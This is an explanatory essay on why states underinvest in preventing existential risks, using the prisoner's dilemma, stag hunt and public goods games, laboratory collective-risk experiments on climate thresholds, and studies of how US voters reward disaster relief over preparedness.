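# Long-term planning, the prisoner's dilemma and global cooperation on existential risk

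## The argument and the games behind it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Writers on the subject most often discuss nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. Asteroids and supervolcanoes count too, but humans have survived natural hazards for some 2,000 centuries, which implies that the chance of extinction from them in any one century is small. There is no comparable track record for human-made risks. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom reported in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that people who had examined the question typically put the total risk for this century at 10 to 20 per cent, though he conceded that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgment. Toby Ord, also an Oxford philosopher and the author of *The Precipice* (2020), put the risk at one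 in six in a podcast interview that Wiblin, Koehler and Harris published as *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (2020).

Few governments spend as though they believed such numbers. In 2020 the Biological Weapons Convention, the global treaty against germ warfare, had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. A common explanation is that the fault lies in incentives more than in ignorance. Political systems reward near-term results, and each state or firm gains by leaving the costly work of prevention to others. People who argue this way usually illustrate it with the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game, and usually cite slow action on climate change and on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches humans across most intellectual work). Step by step, the argument runs like this:

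1. Safety from existential risk is a public good across countries and across generations. Whoever pays for it, everyone benefits, including people who do not exist yet.
2. States and firms act mainly on their own interest.
3. Politicians face short horizons, so benefits that arrive after they leave office count for little.
4. Therefore states and firms supply too little prevention, even where they know the remedy.

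The argument depends mostly on its first premise. In economics, a public good is one that nobody can be excluded from and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for anyone else. Bostrom pointed out that existential safety fits this definition. A country that stops a lethal engineered pandemic protects other countries' people as well as its own, but cannot charge those countries for it. Since even a large nation captures only a small part of the value it creates, economic theory predicts that nations will produce too little existential safety. Bostrom then extended the point to future generations. Even a world state, which could not leave the work to other countries, would capture only the benefit to people now alive. Future people would gladly pay astronomical sums for a little more caution today, but they have no way to offer the money.

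Ord similarly observed in *The Precipice* that reducing existential risk combines the difficulties of global coordination with those of policy across generations. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, took this up in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a lecture he gave in Tasmania. He holds that the marginal social benefit of mitigation effort, M, exceeds its marginal private benefit: MSB(M) > MPB(M). Anyone who considers only the private benefit therefore does too little. Leigh also treats the probability of extinction as rising with the stock of dangerous capability, A, and falling with the stock of defensive capacity, D. Firms and states have strong reasons to raise A, which brings profit or strategic advantage, and weaker reasons to raise D, because the benefits of defence spill over to rivals and to later generations.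 If so, the same firms and states that spend too little on safety are also funding the danger.

How much value goes uncounted is disputed. Bostrom calculated that even if humanity stayed on Earth, 10¹⁶ people could live in the future, so cutting existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objected that Bostrom treats the risk over the whole future as a single quantity that people today can adjust. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would have to keep the risk in every century below about two in a million, and no generation controls what later ones do. Thorstad also cited demographic projections that only 20 to 30 billion people will live after us.

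If those projections are right, future people would still outnumber the living by about three to one, so the premise survives in a reduced form. The argument may not depend on future people at all. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh cited calculations by the economist Charles Jones in which a purely selfish present generation should spend more than 8 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the existential risk from AI. That figure depends on the model's settings, and other settings give about 1 per cent. If either figure is roughly right, indifference to future people cannot fully explain why governments do too little, because they are also failing people who can vote.

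### The prisoner's dilemma

In January 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that worked for the US Air Force, devised a game to test whether real people would end up at the kind of equilibrium John Nash had recently defined. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Two colleagues played the game a hundred times and both cooperated in 60 of the rounds, although mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium when the game is played only once. Later that year Albert Tucker, who had supervised Nash at Princeton, made up a story to explain the game to an audience of psychologists.

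In the version most textbooks now tell, the police hold two partners in crime in separate cells. If both stay silent, both get a short sentence. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets the longest sentence. If both confess, both get a long sentence, though not the longest. Whatever the other does, each prisoner does better by confessing, so both confess and serve longer than if they had stayed silent.

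Game theorists strip away the police and keep the ranking. To cooperate is to bear the cost of the joint interest, and to defect is to decline to bear it. Each player has four possible payoffs: T, the temptation to defect against a cooperator; R, the reward for mutual cooperation; P, the punishment for mutual defection; and S, the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. The usual numbers are 5, 3, 1 and 0, with A's payoff first in each cell:

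| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the table, if B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting in both columns, so game theorists call defection dominant. The same holds for B, so the only equilibrium is the bottom right cell, where both get 1 although both could have had 3. Goodwill between the players doesn't help unless it changes the payoffs, because A's best reply is to defect even if A is certain that B will cooperate.

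### Stag hunt and deadlock

Swapping the payoffs of 5 and 3 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, which some political scientists prefer to call a "trust dilemma" or "assurance game". The name comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's description of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, though any of them can leave at any moment to catch a hare.

| Stag hunt | B cooperates | B defects |
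|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A wants to cooperate if B cooperates and to defect if B defects. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and which one the players reach depends on what they expect of each other. Let p be the probability A assigns to B cooperating. Cooperation gives A 5p on average, and defection gives 3p + (1 − p). Cooperation is therefore better when p exceeds one third, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma defection is better for every value of p.

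Deadlock keeps the dominance of defection and removes the regret. Each side prefers to defect, and both like mutual defection better than mutual cooperation:

| Deadlock | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

Two governments are in deadlock if each prefers having a weapon to living in a world without it. They have nothing to negotiate, even though the weapon may greatly harm bystanders and future generations.

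Mutual defection is an equilibrium in all three games, so an observer who sees two states build missiles or decline to cut emissions cannot tell from that behaviour alone which game they are playing. The distinction matters because each game calls for a different remedy. In a stag hunt, credible information about the other side's intentions can be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty, a side payment or the prospect of future dealings. In deadlock, cooperation has to wait until at least one side's preferences change. Calling a failure to cooperate a prisoner's dilemma is therefore a claim about what the parties preferred, and it needs evidence beyond the failure itself.

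### Ten countries instead of two

Most global problems have more than two players. Suppose ten countries each have one unit of money, and every unit spent on prevention produces benefits worth 3, split equally among all ten. A country that spends its unit gets back only 0.3 from it, which leaves it 0.7 worse off than if it had kept the money, however many others contribute. The other nine gain 2.7 between them.

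If all ten countries contribute, each ends up with 3. If none contributes, each keeps its 1. A single free-rider keeps its own unit and gains 0.3 from each of the other nine countries' contributions, for a total of 3.7. A single contributor among nine free-riders ends up with 0.3. The payoffs follow the familiar order, 3.7 > 3 > 1 > 0.3. This is the public goods game, a prisoner's dilemma with more players, and it is usually what people mean when they blame free-riding for failures to protect the climate or the survival of the species.

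The result in this example depends partly on the countries sharing the benefit equally. A country that received more than a third of the total benefit would get back more than it spent, so it would pay on its own whatever the others did. Technology also matters. Bostrom gives the example of defence against asteroids, which any state with a space industry could build alone. Such a good needs only one willing and able country, and a country may provide it out of self-interest if the damage at home would otherwise be bad enough.

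At the other extreme Bostrom put arms races and dangerous lines of research, where a single defector could undo whatever the others achieve together. Whether such a case is a prisoner's dilemma depends on what the defector stands to gain. If prevention works only when all ten countries pay, each then ends up with 3, and otherwise those who paid lose their money, a country that is sure of the other nine prefers to pay, because it gets 3 instead of the 1 it would get by not paying. This is a stag hunt with ten players, and it requires far more confidence than the two-player version. If every other country pays with the same independent probability, that probability must reach about 89 per cent before paying makes sense. But if a country could get more than 3 by carrying on alone with the forbidden research, it would be back in the prisoner's dilemma.

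### When repetition rescues cooperation

Nash objected that the hundred rounds of the RAND experiment amounted to one long game, because the same two players met each time and could respond to each other's earlier moves. States are in the same position because they deal with each other year after year, and a government that cheats on an agreement can expect others to respond.

Suppose that both players follow a simple rule: cooperate until the other defects, then defect for ever. Let w, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a player gives to the next round relative to this one. It reflects both patience and the chance that a next round will take place. A player who always cooperates receives R each time, for a total of

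R + wR + w²R + … = R / (1 − w).

A player who defects now receives T once and P in every later round, for a total of T + wP / (1 − w). Cooperation is at least as good when

R / (1 − w) ≥ T + wP / (1 − w),

and a little rearranging turns this into

w ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. Cheating gains two points in the current round and loses two in every later round, so a player who values the next round at least half as much as the current one should resist it. Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because permanent defection is also an equilibrium. If each side expects the other to defect in every round, neither gains by cooperating. With a long enough future, the prisoner's dilemma resembles a stag hunt, in which each player's best choice depends on what they expect the other to do.

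Existential risk weakens this remedy in several ways. A threat to retaliate next time deters little when the loss is irreversible and there may be no next time. Bostrom added that societies cannot learn from a failure of this kind. Yet if defection brought certain ruin on everyone, cooperation would become easier, because the defector would be giving up all later rounds for a single payoff of 5. The threshold would fall from 0.5 to 0.4. Cooperation is harder when defection brings a private gain and only a small chance of shared catastrophe. A state that then retaliates with recklessness of its own raises the risk to its own people, so its rival may reasonably doubt that it would.

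Danger may also lower w. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) presents extinction risk as a source of impatience that having children cannot offset. People who fear only their own death can still invest for their descendants, but extinction would kill the descendants too. As a rough illustration, the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, assumed an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year. If society discounts the future by a further 1 per cent a year for other reasons, all future welfare is worth about 91 times this year's (1/0.011). Raising the extinction risk to 1 per cent a year lowers the multiple to 50, which leaves less to protect and less reason to pay for protecting it. However, a measure that removed a tenth of the extinction risk would be worth about three times as much in the riskier world. The paradox holds when a given outlay buys a fixed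 reduction in risk, and may disappear when it buys a proportional one.

If a player can defect for k rounds before the other notices, the condition becomes wᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P). With the same payoffs, w must be at least 0.71 for a delay of two rounds and 0.93 for a delay of ten. Verification by inspectors and satellites shortens k by letting each party check that the others are keeping an agreement. It also protects honest parties from false suspicion, which would end cooperation for good under an unforgiving rule.

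None of these mechanisms works with people who do not exist yet, because they cannot reward the present generation or retaliate against it. Thorstad observed that each generation also has only limited means to monitor and punish selfishness in later generations. In his example, the aim is an average risk of one in a million per century. If the present generation runs a risk of one in ten, at least 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk at all to bring the average down to that level.

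### Three obstacles that look alike

Free-riding between countries, neglect of the future within a country, and a lack of trust or information can each lead to too little prevention. The usual argument tends not to distinguish them. Bostrom's imaginary world state shows how the first two differ. It would have no foreign neighbours to exploit, so free-riding between countries would vanish, but it could still neglect its future citizens. Conversely, ten separate governments with unlimited patience would still contribute nothing in a single round of the public goods game, because each would get back only 0.3 for every 1 it contributed. Patience would help them only if the game were repeated and they could see what the others were doing. Better information can resolve a stag hunt by itself, but not a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once.

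When a government neglects precautions that mainly benefit its own population, such as flood defences, free-riding by other countries cannot explain the neglect. The more likely cause is political short-termism, the tendency to prefer near-term benefits to larger long-term ones. If distrust is what prevents an agreement, reaching one should become easier once the parties can inspect one another. Inspection alone should achieve little if the obstacle is free-riding, and an agreement should then hold only where members lose something by leaving it. Disaster policy, nuclear arms control, the ozone treaty, the climate negotiations and the AI race differ enough on these points to help distinguish between these explanations.

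Not all of them concern existential risks in the strict sense. Bostrom classed the thinning of the ozone layer as a global harm that people could endure. Sources disagree about whether climate change is an existential risk. Leigh said that nuclear weapons and catastrophic climate change made human extinction an immediate possibility in the twentieth century. Ord was more doubtful in a 2020 interview published by Wiblin and colleagues. He had looked into the runaway greenhouse effect, in which the oceans evaporate and all complex life dies, and found a paper in *Nature* that ruled it out at any level of carbon dioxide. He also thought a "moist greenhouse", which might add about 40°C, was improbable, but scientists were less sure it could be ruled out, and some models allowed it.

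Free-riding can occur even when extinction is not at stake, so climate policy can test that part of the argument however the dispute is resolved. It is a weaker guide to dangers that arrive all at once, because warming builds up over decades and governments that have done too little can see some of the damage and change course.

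## Laboratory groups that must pay to avoid a shared loss

Disputes about which game governments are playing are hard to settle because nobody can look up what a government would gain by defecting. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs, and participants take home real money that depends on their own and others' choices. Since 2008, researchers have used such a game to study groups that must pay in advance to avoid a loss that would hit every member.

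### Six players and a target of €120

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the game. Six players, who cannot talk to each other, each receive €40. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund and then sees what the others gave. If the fund reaches €120, everyone keeps whatever they have left, and the fund pays for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it falls short, the players lose all their remaining money with a probability they have known from the start, which was 90, 50 or 10 per cent depending on the group.

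If every player gives an equal share of the target, which is €2 a round or €20 in all, each keeps €20 for certain. A player who gives nothing in a group that misses the target still has €40, but keeps it only if the loss doesn't happen. At a 90 per cent risk of loss, that €40 is worth €4 on average (0.1 × €40).

| Risk of losing everything | Equal share, target reached | Nothing given, target missed | Groups that reached the target |
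|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 on average | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 on average | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 on average | 0 of 10 |

When the risk of loss is 90 per cent, the game is a coordination problem, much like a stag hunt. If the other five players give €20 each, the sixth keeps €20 by also giving €20 and can expect only €4 by giving nothing. If the other five give nothing, the sixth cannot reach €120 alone and does best to give nothing too. Both outcomes are equilibria, and all six players prefer the one in which they pay.

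Half the groups still missed the target, though only narrowly. One likely reason is that a group can reach €120 through many different combinations of contributions. If one player gives nothing and the other five give €24 each, the free-rider keeps €40 and the others keep €16. None of the five gains by stopping, because €16 is still far better than €4. So it can make sense for a player to give little early on and hope the others make up the difference, but if several players try this, the group may run out of rounds.

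At a 50 per cent risk of loss, paying and gambling are worth the same on average, and only a cautious player has a reason to prefer the certain €20. At 10 per cent, even the group as a whole does better on average by not paying. Six players who reach the target keep €120 between them, whereas six who give nothing can expect €216. This is deadlock, as described in the previous section, and the groups that missed the target were right not to pay enough to reach it.

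### When nobody knows how much is enough

Those players knew that €120 would prevent the loss. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested what happens when a group doesn't know how much is enough. In the experiment, 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, played in groups of ten. Each student could give up to 20 poker chips to a joint project. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip given paid €0.05 to each member of the group, to represent the gradual benefits of cutting emissions. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost a further €15 on average.

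The students made their contributions only once, after five practice rounds. Before doing so, each proposed a total for the group and pledged an amount of their own, and neither statement was binding. Ten groups played each of four treatments. The table gives average totals per group, in chips:

| Threshold | Loss if missed | Proposed | Pledged | Given | Groups that escaped the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
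| 150 | €15 | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the threshold roughly halved what people gave, even though they proposed and pledged more, while uncertainty about the damage made no significant difference. When the threshold was known, two groups failed, each because a single student gave far less than promised.

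The payoffs explain most of this. Suppose the threshold is 150 chips and the other nine players give 15 each, 135 in total. The tenth player's 15 chips cost €6 (ten cheap ones and five expensive ones) and return €0.75, for a net cost of €5.25. If the tenth player withholds them, the group misses the threshold and that player loses €15. Paying is better even when the size of the loss is uncertain, because the smallest possible loss, €10, still exceeds €5.25. As in a stag hunt, a player who trusts the others to pay wants to pay too.

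Suppose instead that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200. No single player's contribution then decides whether the group avoids the loss. Within that range, each extra chip lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. One per cent of €15 is €0.15, and the chip also returns €0.05, so it is worth €0.20 to its buyer. An expensive chip costs €1, so a self-interested player won't buy one whatever the others do. But the chip is worth €0.20 to each of the ten players, or €2 to the group. The players therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best to buy no expensive chips but the group would do best to buy all 200 chips.

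If nobody buys expensive chips, the group can give at most 100 chips, too few to lower the risk at all. A cheap chip then returns €0.05 for the €0.10 it costs, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to give nothing.

The students gave more than that. Under an uncertain threshold, about 30 per cent gave nothing, but a slightly larger share gave exactly ten chips, which cost them only €1. Barrett and Dannenberg interpret this as a compromise between self-interest and the interest of the group. Even so, 16 of the 20 groups were certain to suffer the loss. The other four still faced a risk of at least 80 per cent, and all four suffered the loss too.

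Barrett and Dannenberg found that uncertainty about the damage did not reduce cooperation. This is consistent with the 2008 experiment, in which groups did worse as the loss became less likely, because lowering the risk from 90 to 10 per cent also lowered the average loss. Barrett and Dannenberg kept the average at €15 and varied only the spread around it. In both experiments, people responded to the average loss rather than to doubt about the exact amount.

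### How much uncertainty is too much

The same reasoning gives a dividing line, which Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, derived and then tested. Let X be the loss, c the price of an expensive chip, b the benefit that each chip returns to its buyer, and W the width of the range in which the threshold may lie. One more chip lowers the chance of the loss by 1/W, so it is worth X/W to a player who is helping to make the group completely safe. Paying is an equilibrium when

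X / W ≥ c − b, or W ≤ X / (c − b).

With a loss of €15, a price of €1 and a benefit of €0.05, the limit on the range's width is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. A range of 145 to 155 is 10 chips wide, which is narrow enough, while a range of 140 to 160 is 20 chips wide, which is slightly too wide.

In an experiment with 500 students, behaviour changed close to that line. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, four of ten groups gave enough to be completely safe, and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping the loss. No group escaped when the threshold lay between 140 and 160, and groups facing wider ranges did no better. Reducing scientific uncertainty may therefore not improve cooperation until the range becomes quite narrow.

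However, the limit also depends on the size of the loss. If the students had stood to lose €100 instead of €15, the limit would have risen to about 105 chips, and a threshold anywhere between 100 and 200 would have left them in a coordination problem. An uncertain threshold creates a prisoner's dilemma only when each player's loss is small enough relative to the price of the last units of safety. A danger that could kill everyone may threaten each country with a loss so large that paying is worthwhile even when nobody knows where the threshold lies.

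An experiment with 884 people in Sweden and the Philippines fits this reading. In *Cooperation in the face of disaster*, Luistro Jonsson and Jonsson (2025) had groups of four play 20 rounds in which a disaster could strike repeatedly. In most versions, each round had a 40 per cent chance of a check, and a group lost all its savings if it was checked and its members had given less than 60 of their 80 units. People gave 27 per cent more under the threat of disaster than in an ordinary public goods game. They gave even more when the threshold could lie anywhere from 50 to 70, and their contributions rose towards 70. Within that range, an extra unit cost its giver 0.6 units net and cut the risk of losing everything by about two percentage points, so it paid for itself once a player had about 32 units at stake, which players could save within two rounds.

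These players knew from the outset how wide the range was, but real warnings arrive after years of doubt. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) therefore changed the information halfway through the game in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Groups of six in Western Australia played ten rounds. Each player started with $40 and stood to lose 90 per cent of what remained if their group gave too little. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 gave $119 on average, while groups that knew only that it was between $0 and $240 gave $101. When a warning before the sixth round narrowed the range to between $84 and $156, groups gave $109, which was not a statistically reliable increase. A warning that narrowed it to between $108 and $132 raised the average to $124. A late warning can therefore revive cooperation if it is precise enough, although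 the improvement in groups' chances of avoiding the loss was not statistically reliable.

### Promises, wealth and other worries

Communication helps most when people have a reason to keep their promises. In Barrett and Dannenberg's first experiment, 98 per cent of players who knew the threshold gave at least what they had pledged. When the threshold was uncertain, about four in five gave less than they had pledged. Most of these players said afterwards that they had used their pledges to encourage others to give.

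Players who did not know the threshold also trusted each other less. Only about one in ten of them trusted the others "very much" to keep their pledges, compared with about half of those who knew it. Yet the groups hardly differed in how much they trusted people in general. The payoffs caused the low trust, and more trusting students would probably have had little reason to behave differently.

In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011), Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues combined promises with unequal wealth. They used the €120 game with a 50 per cent risk, but a computer made the choices in the first three rounds. It took €6 from each player in equal groups, while in unequal groups it took €12 from each of three "poor" players and nothing from three "rich" ones. Five of ten equal groups reached the target, compared with two of ten unequal groups.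 When players could announce how much they intended to give, seven equal groups and six unequal groups reached it.

With only ten groups per treatment, chance would produce a gap at least as large as five to two in that direction about one time in six, even if inequality made no difference. The details of play are more informative. In unequal groups that succeeded, rich players gave an average of €3.17 in the first round they controlled, compared with €2.06 in unequal groups that failed. This is partly because rich players' money counted towards the target, but poor players were also unwilling to make up the shortfall when rich players gave less. Ninety per cent of poor players and 62 per cent of rich players agreed that the rich should give more.

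A group can succeed and still share the cost unfairly. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues, 2018) describes the game as played by 324 members of the public, aged 11 to 73, at a fair in Barcelona, with a 90 per cent risk of loss. Every group reached the €120 target. In the unequal groups, players who started with €20 gave about 71 per cent of their money, while those who started with €60 gave about 47 per cent. The poorest players finished with less than €6 on average, which was more than the €2 they could expect if they kept everything and the group failed.

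Larger groups find it harder to coordinate. Wang, Jusup and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, recruited 351 students in Kunming, China, and let some groups answer yes-or-no questions between rounds about how they felt the game was going. This raised the success rate from just over 50 per cent to more than 90 per cent in groups of three, and from just over 30 to about 60 per cent in groups of seven. In groups of eleven it rose only from about 10 to 20 per cent, or roughly one extra group out of eight. Two replications, one of them with volunteers from 33 nations, gave nearly the same results. Almost 200 countries take part in climate negotiations, so the lower success of larger groups is a bad sign if every country's contribution matters, but less so if a few large countries can make most of the contributions.

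Governments also have other dangers to worry about. Standard theory predicts that such worries make cautious people more cautious, which could discourage them from paying into a fund that may fail. Luo, de Boer and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative climate action under background risk*, tested this with 312 people, mostly students, in Bonn. Groups that missed the target lost 90 per cent of their remaining money for certain. In two treatments, every player also faced a 20 per cent chance of losing everything, whether or not the group succeeded. The target was reached by 15 of 17 groups without this outside risk, 15 of 17 with it, and 17 of 18 in a version that raised players' savings by a quarter to offset it. Players who faced the risk also gave more in the first round than those who did not.

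The success rate in Bonn was much higher than in 2008, although an equal share again left players with 20 units, against an average of 4. Luo and colleagues suggest that players may also have contributed because the fund's money bought real carbon certificates. The certainty of the loss may also have made players concentrate on avoiding it. Whatever the cause, success rates that vary from 50 per cent in one place to 88 per cent in another and 100 per cent at the Barcelona fair are what one would expect of a coordination problem.

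### From students to states

Most of these players were students, and the sums were small. In Bonn, players earned an average of €4.33 from the climate game. It is reasonable to question how well the results apply to governments that must close coal mines or give up weapons.

The objection that students are unusual is the easiest to answer. The Barcelona players were visitors to a fair, and Rocha, Schill and colleagues found in *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty* (2020) that 256 Colombian fishers also cooperated on average in a fishing game with thresholds. The differences between individuals and states are more serious. A government decides through ministries and parliaments, hears from industries that would lose money, and passes much of the cost and the damage to other people. Tavoni and colleagues themselves warned against extrapolating too freely, because many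 effects of warming are gradual and countries will not suffer equally.

The experiments also leave out much that might help groups cooperate. Barrett and Dannenberg's players contributed once, anonymously, and could neither punish a defector nor offer a side payment. States can do both. Cooperation collapsed under an uncertain threshold when players had only fear of the loss and unenforceable promises to rely on, which doesn't show that a treaty with penalties would collapse too.

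Experiments can isolate incentives. Barrett and Dannenberg assigned students to treatments at random and described the game in neutral terms, without mentioning climate change. The groups had the same money and the same opportunity to talk. Giving fell by half when the threshold was uncertain, and no other systematic difference between the groups could explain the fall. Comparing real treaties can't isolate a cause in this way, because treaties differ in membership, cost, timing and much else at once. The direction of such an effect is therefore more likely to apply to states than its size, and there is little reason to expect 80 per cent of real negotiations to succeed just because eight groups out of ten did.

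Even a perfect experiment could not show which game states are playing, because the experimenter chose the payoffs. Players in Magdeburg paid and suffered any loss within the same session, whereas a politician may pay now for protection against a loss that will fall on a successor. In the game with a known threshold of 150 chips, each player's share had a net cost of €5.25. A player who counted only a third of the €15 loss would value it at €5 and would be better off giving nothing, although the group would still gain by paying, even at that reduced value. Short horizons can thus turn a coordination problem back into a prisoner's dilemma without any change in the danger. Only governments' actual decisions can show how heavily they discount future losses.

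## Disaster and pandemic preparedness: what voters reward

Levees on the lower Mississippi protect Americans and hardly anyone else. American disaster policy is therefore a fairly clean test of political short-termism, because free-riding between countries doesn't confound it.

A government that builds flood defences pays for them immediately, but most of the benefit comes only when there is a flood. A severe flood with a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year has about a 4 per cent chance of happening within a four-year term, so the government that paid will usually face voters with nothing to show for the money. Even if the flood comes and the defences hold, people see dry streets, which look the same as streets that were never in danger. Disaster relief avoids these problems for politicians because the victims know they have lost something and the cheque arrives while the government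 that sent it is still in office.

### Votes for relief, none for prevention

Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether voters behave this way in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*. They combined election results, federal spending and disaster damage for 3,141 US counties, leaving out Alaska, which does not report votes by county. The data covered the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief consisted mostly of direct payments, for example to farmers who had lost crops. Preparedness included flood control, training for firefighters and planning for hurricanes. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, almost 16 times the $195 million a year it spent on preparedness.

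Flood-prone counties differ from dry ones in ways that affect how they vote, so Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself from one election to the next, adjusting for the national swing, the damage it had suffered and its previous vote. Where relief in the three years before an election rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect. Any reward for it larger than about a seventh of the reward for relief would fall outside the estimate's margin of error.

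The preparedness spending that voters ignored was valuable. Counties that had received 1 per cent more of it over the previous two election cycles had about 0.105 per cent less damage. One per cent of that spending was $6.7 million, and 0.105 per cent of the damage in an average cycle was $49.4 million, so each dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage within a single cycle. Because defences last longer than one cycle, the total benefit is about $15 per dollar spent, assuming an interest rate of 4 per cent a year and defences that lose 6 per cent of their effect a year.

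The $15 estimate is uncertain. The standard error on the 0.105 implies a range of about $1.60 to $13 for the single-cycle return, though even the low end is above a dollar. The estimate is also an average over projects that governments chose to fund. They presumably funded the most urgent ones first, so the next project would probably return less.

The finding about votes is observational, because nobody assigned relief at random. Counties received 1.8 per cent more relief for each extra percentage point of past support for the president's party. Healy and Malhotra controlled for past support, but they could not rule out that presidents also sent money to places that were turning towards them for other reasons.

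The paper's results fit poorly with simple impatience, despite its title. Relief paid in the year before an election had about the same effect as relief over three years, which is odd if voters care mainly about the recent past. Preparedness projects that began and finished within one presidential term earned no votes either. Voters did respond to who received the money, rewarding relief that went directly to individuals but not relief spent on public purposes such as clearing debris. Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness money went to individuals, so we cannot tell from the data whether voters would reward, say, a grant for storm shutters. They may dislike paying for prevention, or they may simply prefer money that goes directly to individuals.

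Politicians do sometimes invest in prevention, usually after a disaster has made the danger vivid. Experts described California's Central Valley levees as a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005. Large-scale action followed only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August, and in 2006 Californians approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control with 64 per cent of the vote. The concern can fade quickly. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents put repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding, but by mid-2008 only 2 per cent named hurricane protection as their top concern. (The two questions were not identical, so the fall may be somewhat smaller than it looks.)

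Limited evidence suggests that governments can make prevention visible without a disaster. In the late 1990s the federal emergency agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for a programme called Project Impact, which involved local businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats' share of the vote held up 1.9 points better in counties with these grants than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this result only suggestive, because the agency chose the communities, which may have differed from others in other ways.

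### Impatience or distrust

Voters might also turn down a long-term investment because they doubt that the government will deliver. A person whose impatience makes a benefit worth 2 per cent less for each year of delay would value it the same as a perfectly patient person who sees a 2 per cent chance each year that politicians will raid the fund. Both would value a benefit five years away at about 90 per cent of its face value and one 40 years away at about 45 per cent, and they would give identical answers in an ordinary opinion poll. *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys* criticises standard measures of patience for the same reason, as they tend to mix a dislike of waiting with a dislike of risk.

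The political scientists Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews tried to separate the two in a survey experiment, run in two waves in 2008 and published as *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012). Their earlier paper, *Does Timing Matter?* (2008), covers the first wave, with 1,067 American adults. Everyone read about a plan to rescue Social Security, the public pension system. The plan would raise taxes and cut pensions slightly straight away, and the savings would prevent much larger tax rises and cuts later. Participants were randomly assigned to read that the trouble would arrive in five, ten or 40 years.

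On a scale from 0 to 1, support was 0.10 higher when the benefit was five years away than when it was 40 years away. The delay had much the same effect on people who read versions with larger later benefits, which kept the return constant. This suggests that the gap was not mainly a response to the lower return from waiting longer for the same benefit, which was about 2 per cent a year over 40 years, against 15 per cent over five.

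Jacobs and Matthews then divided people by whether they thought the government wastes "a lot" of tax money. Among those who did, willingness to pay fell by 18.4 points out of 100 as the benefit moved from five to 40 years away. Among the rest, the delay made no detectable difference. If impatience were the main cause, willingness to pay should have fallen in both groups.

This is good evidence that distrust matters, but it has weaknesses. Jacobs and Matthews measured trust and did not assign it, so people who distrust the government may differ in other ways that matter. The pattern also appeared with only one of three questions about trust, and clearly only when the survey asked about willingness to pay. They had a reason to expect this, since that trust question was about the use of money, but a result predicted in advance would be more convincing. They also randomly assigned some people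 to read that experts thought the plan would work. In the first wave, this barely changed what people believed about its chances. In *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier*, Jacobs and Matthews (2013) reported that in the full study such reassurance significantly reduced the effect of delay. Not every later survey experiment has found that trust matters in this way.

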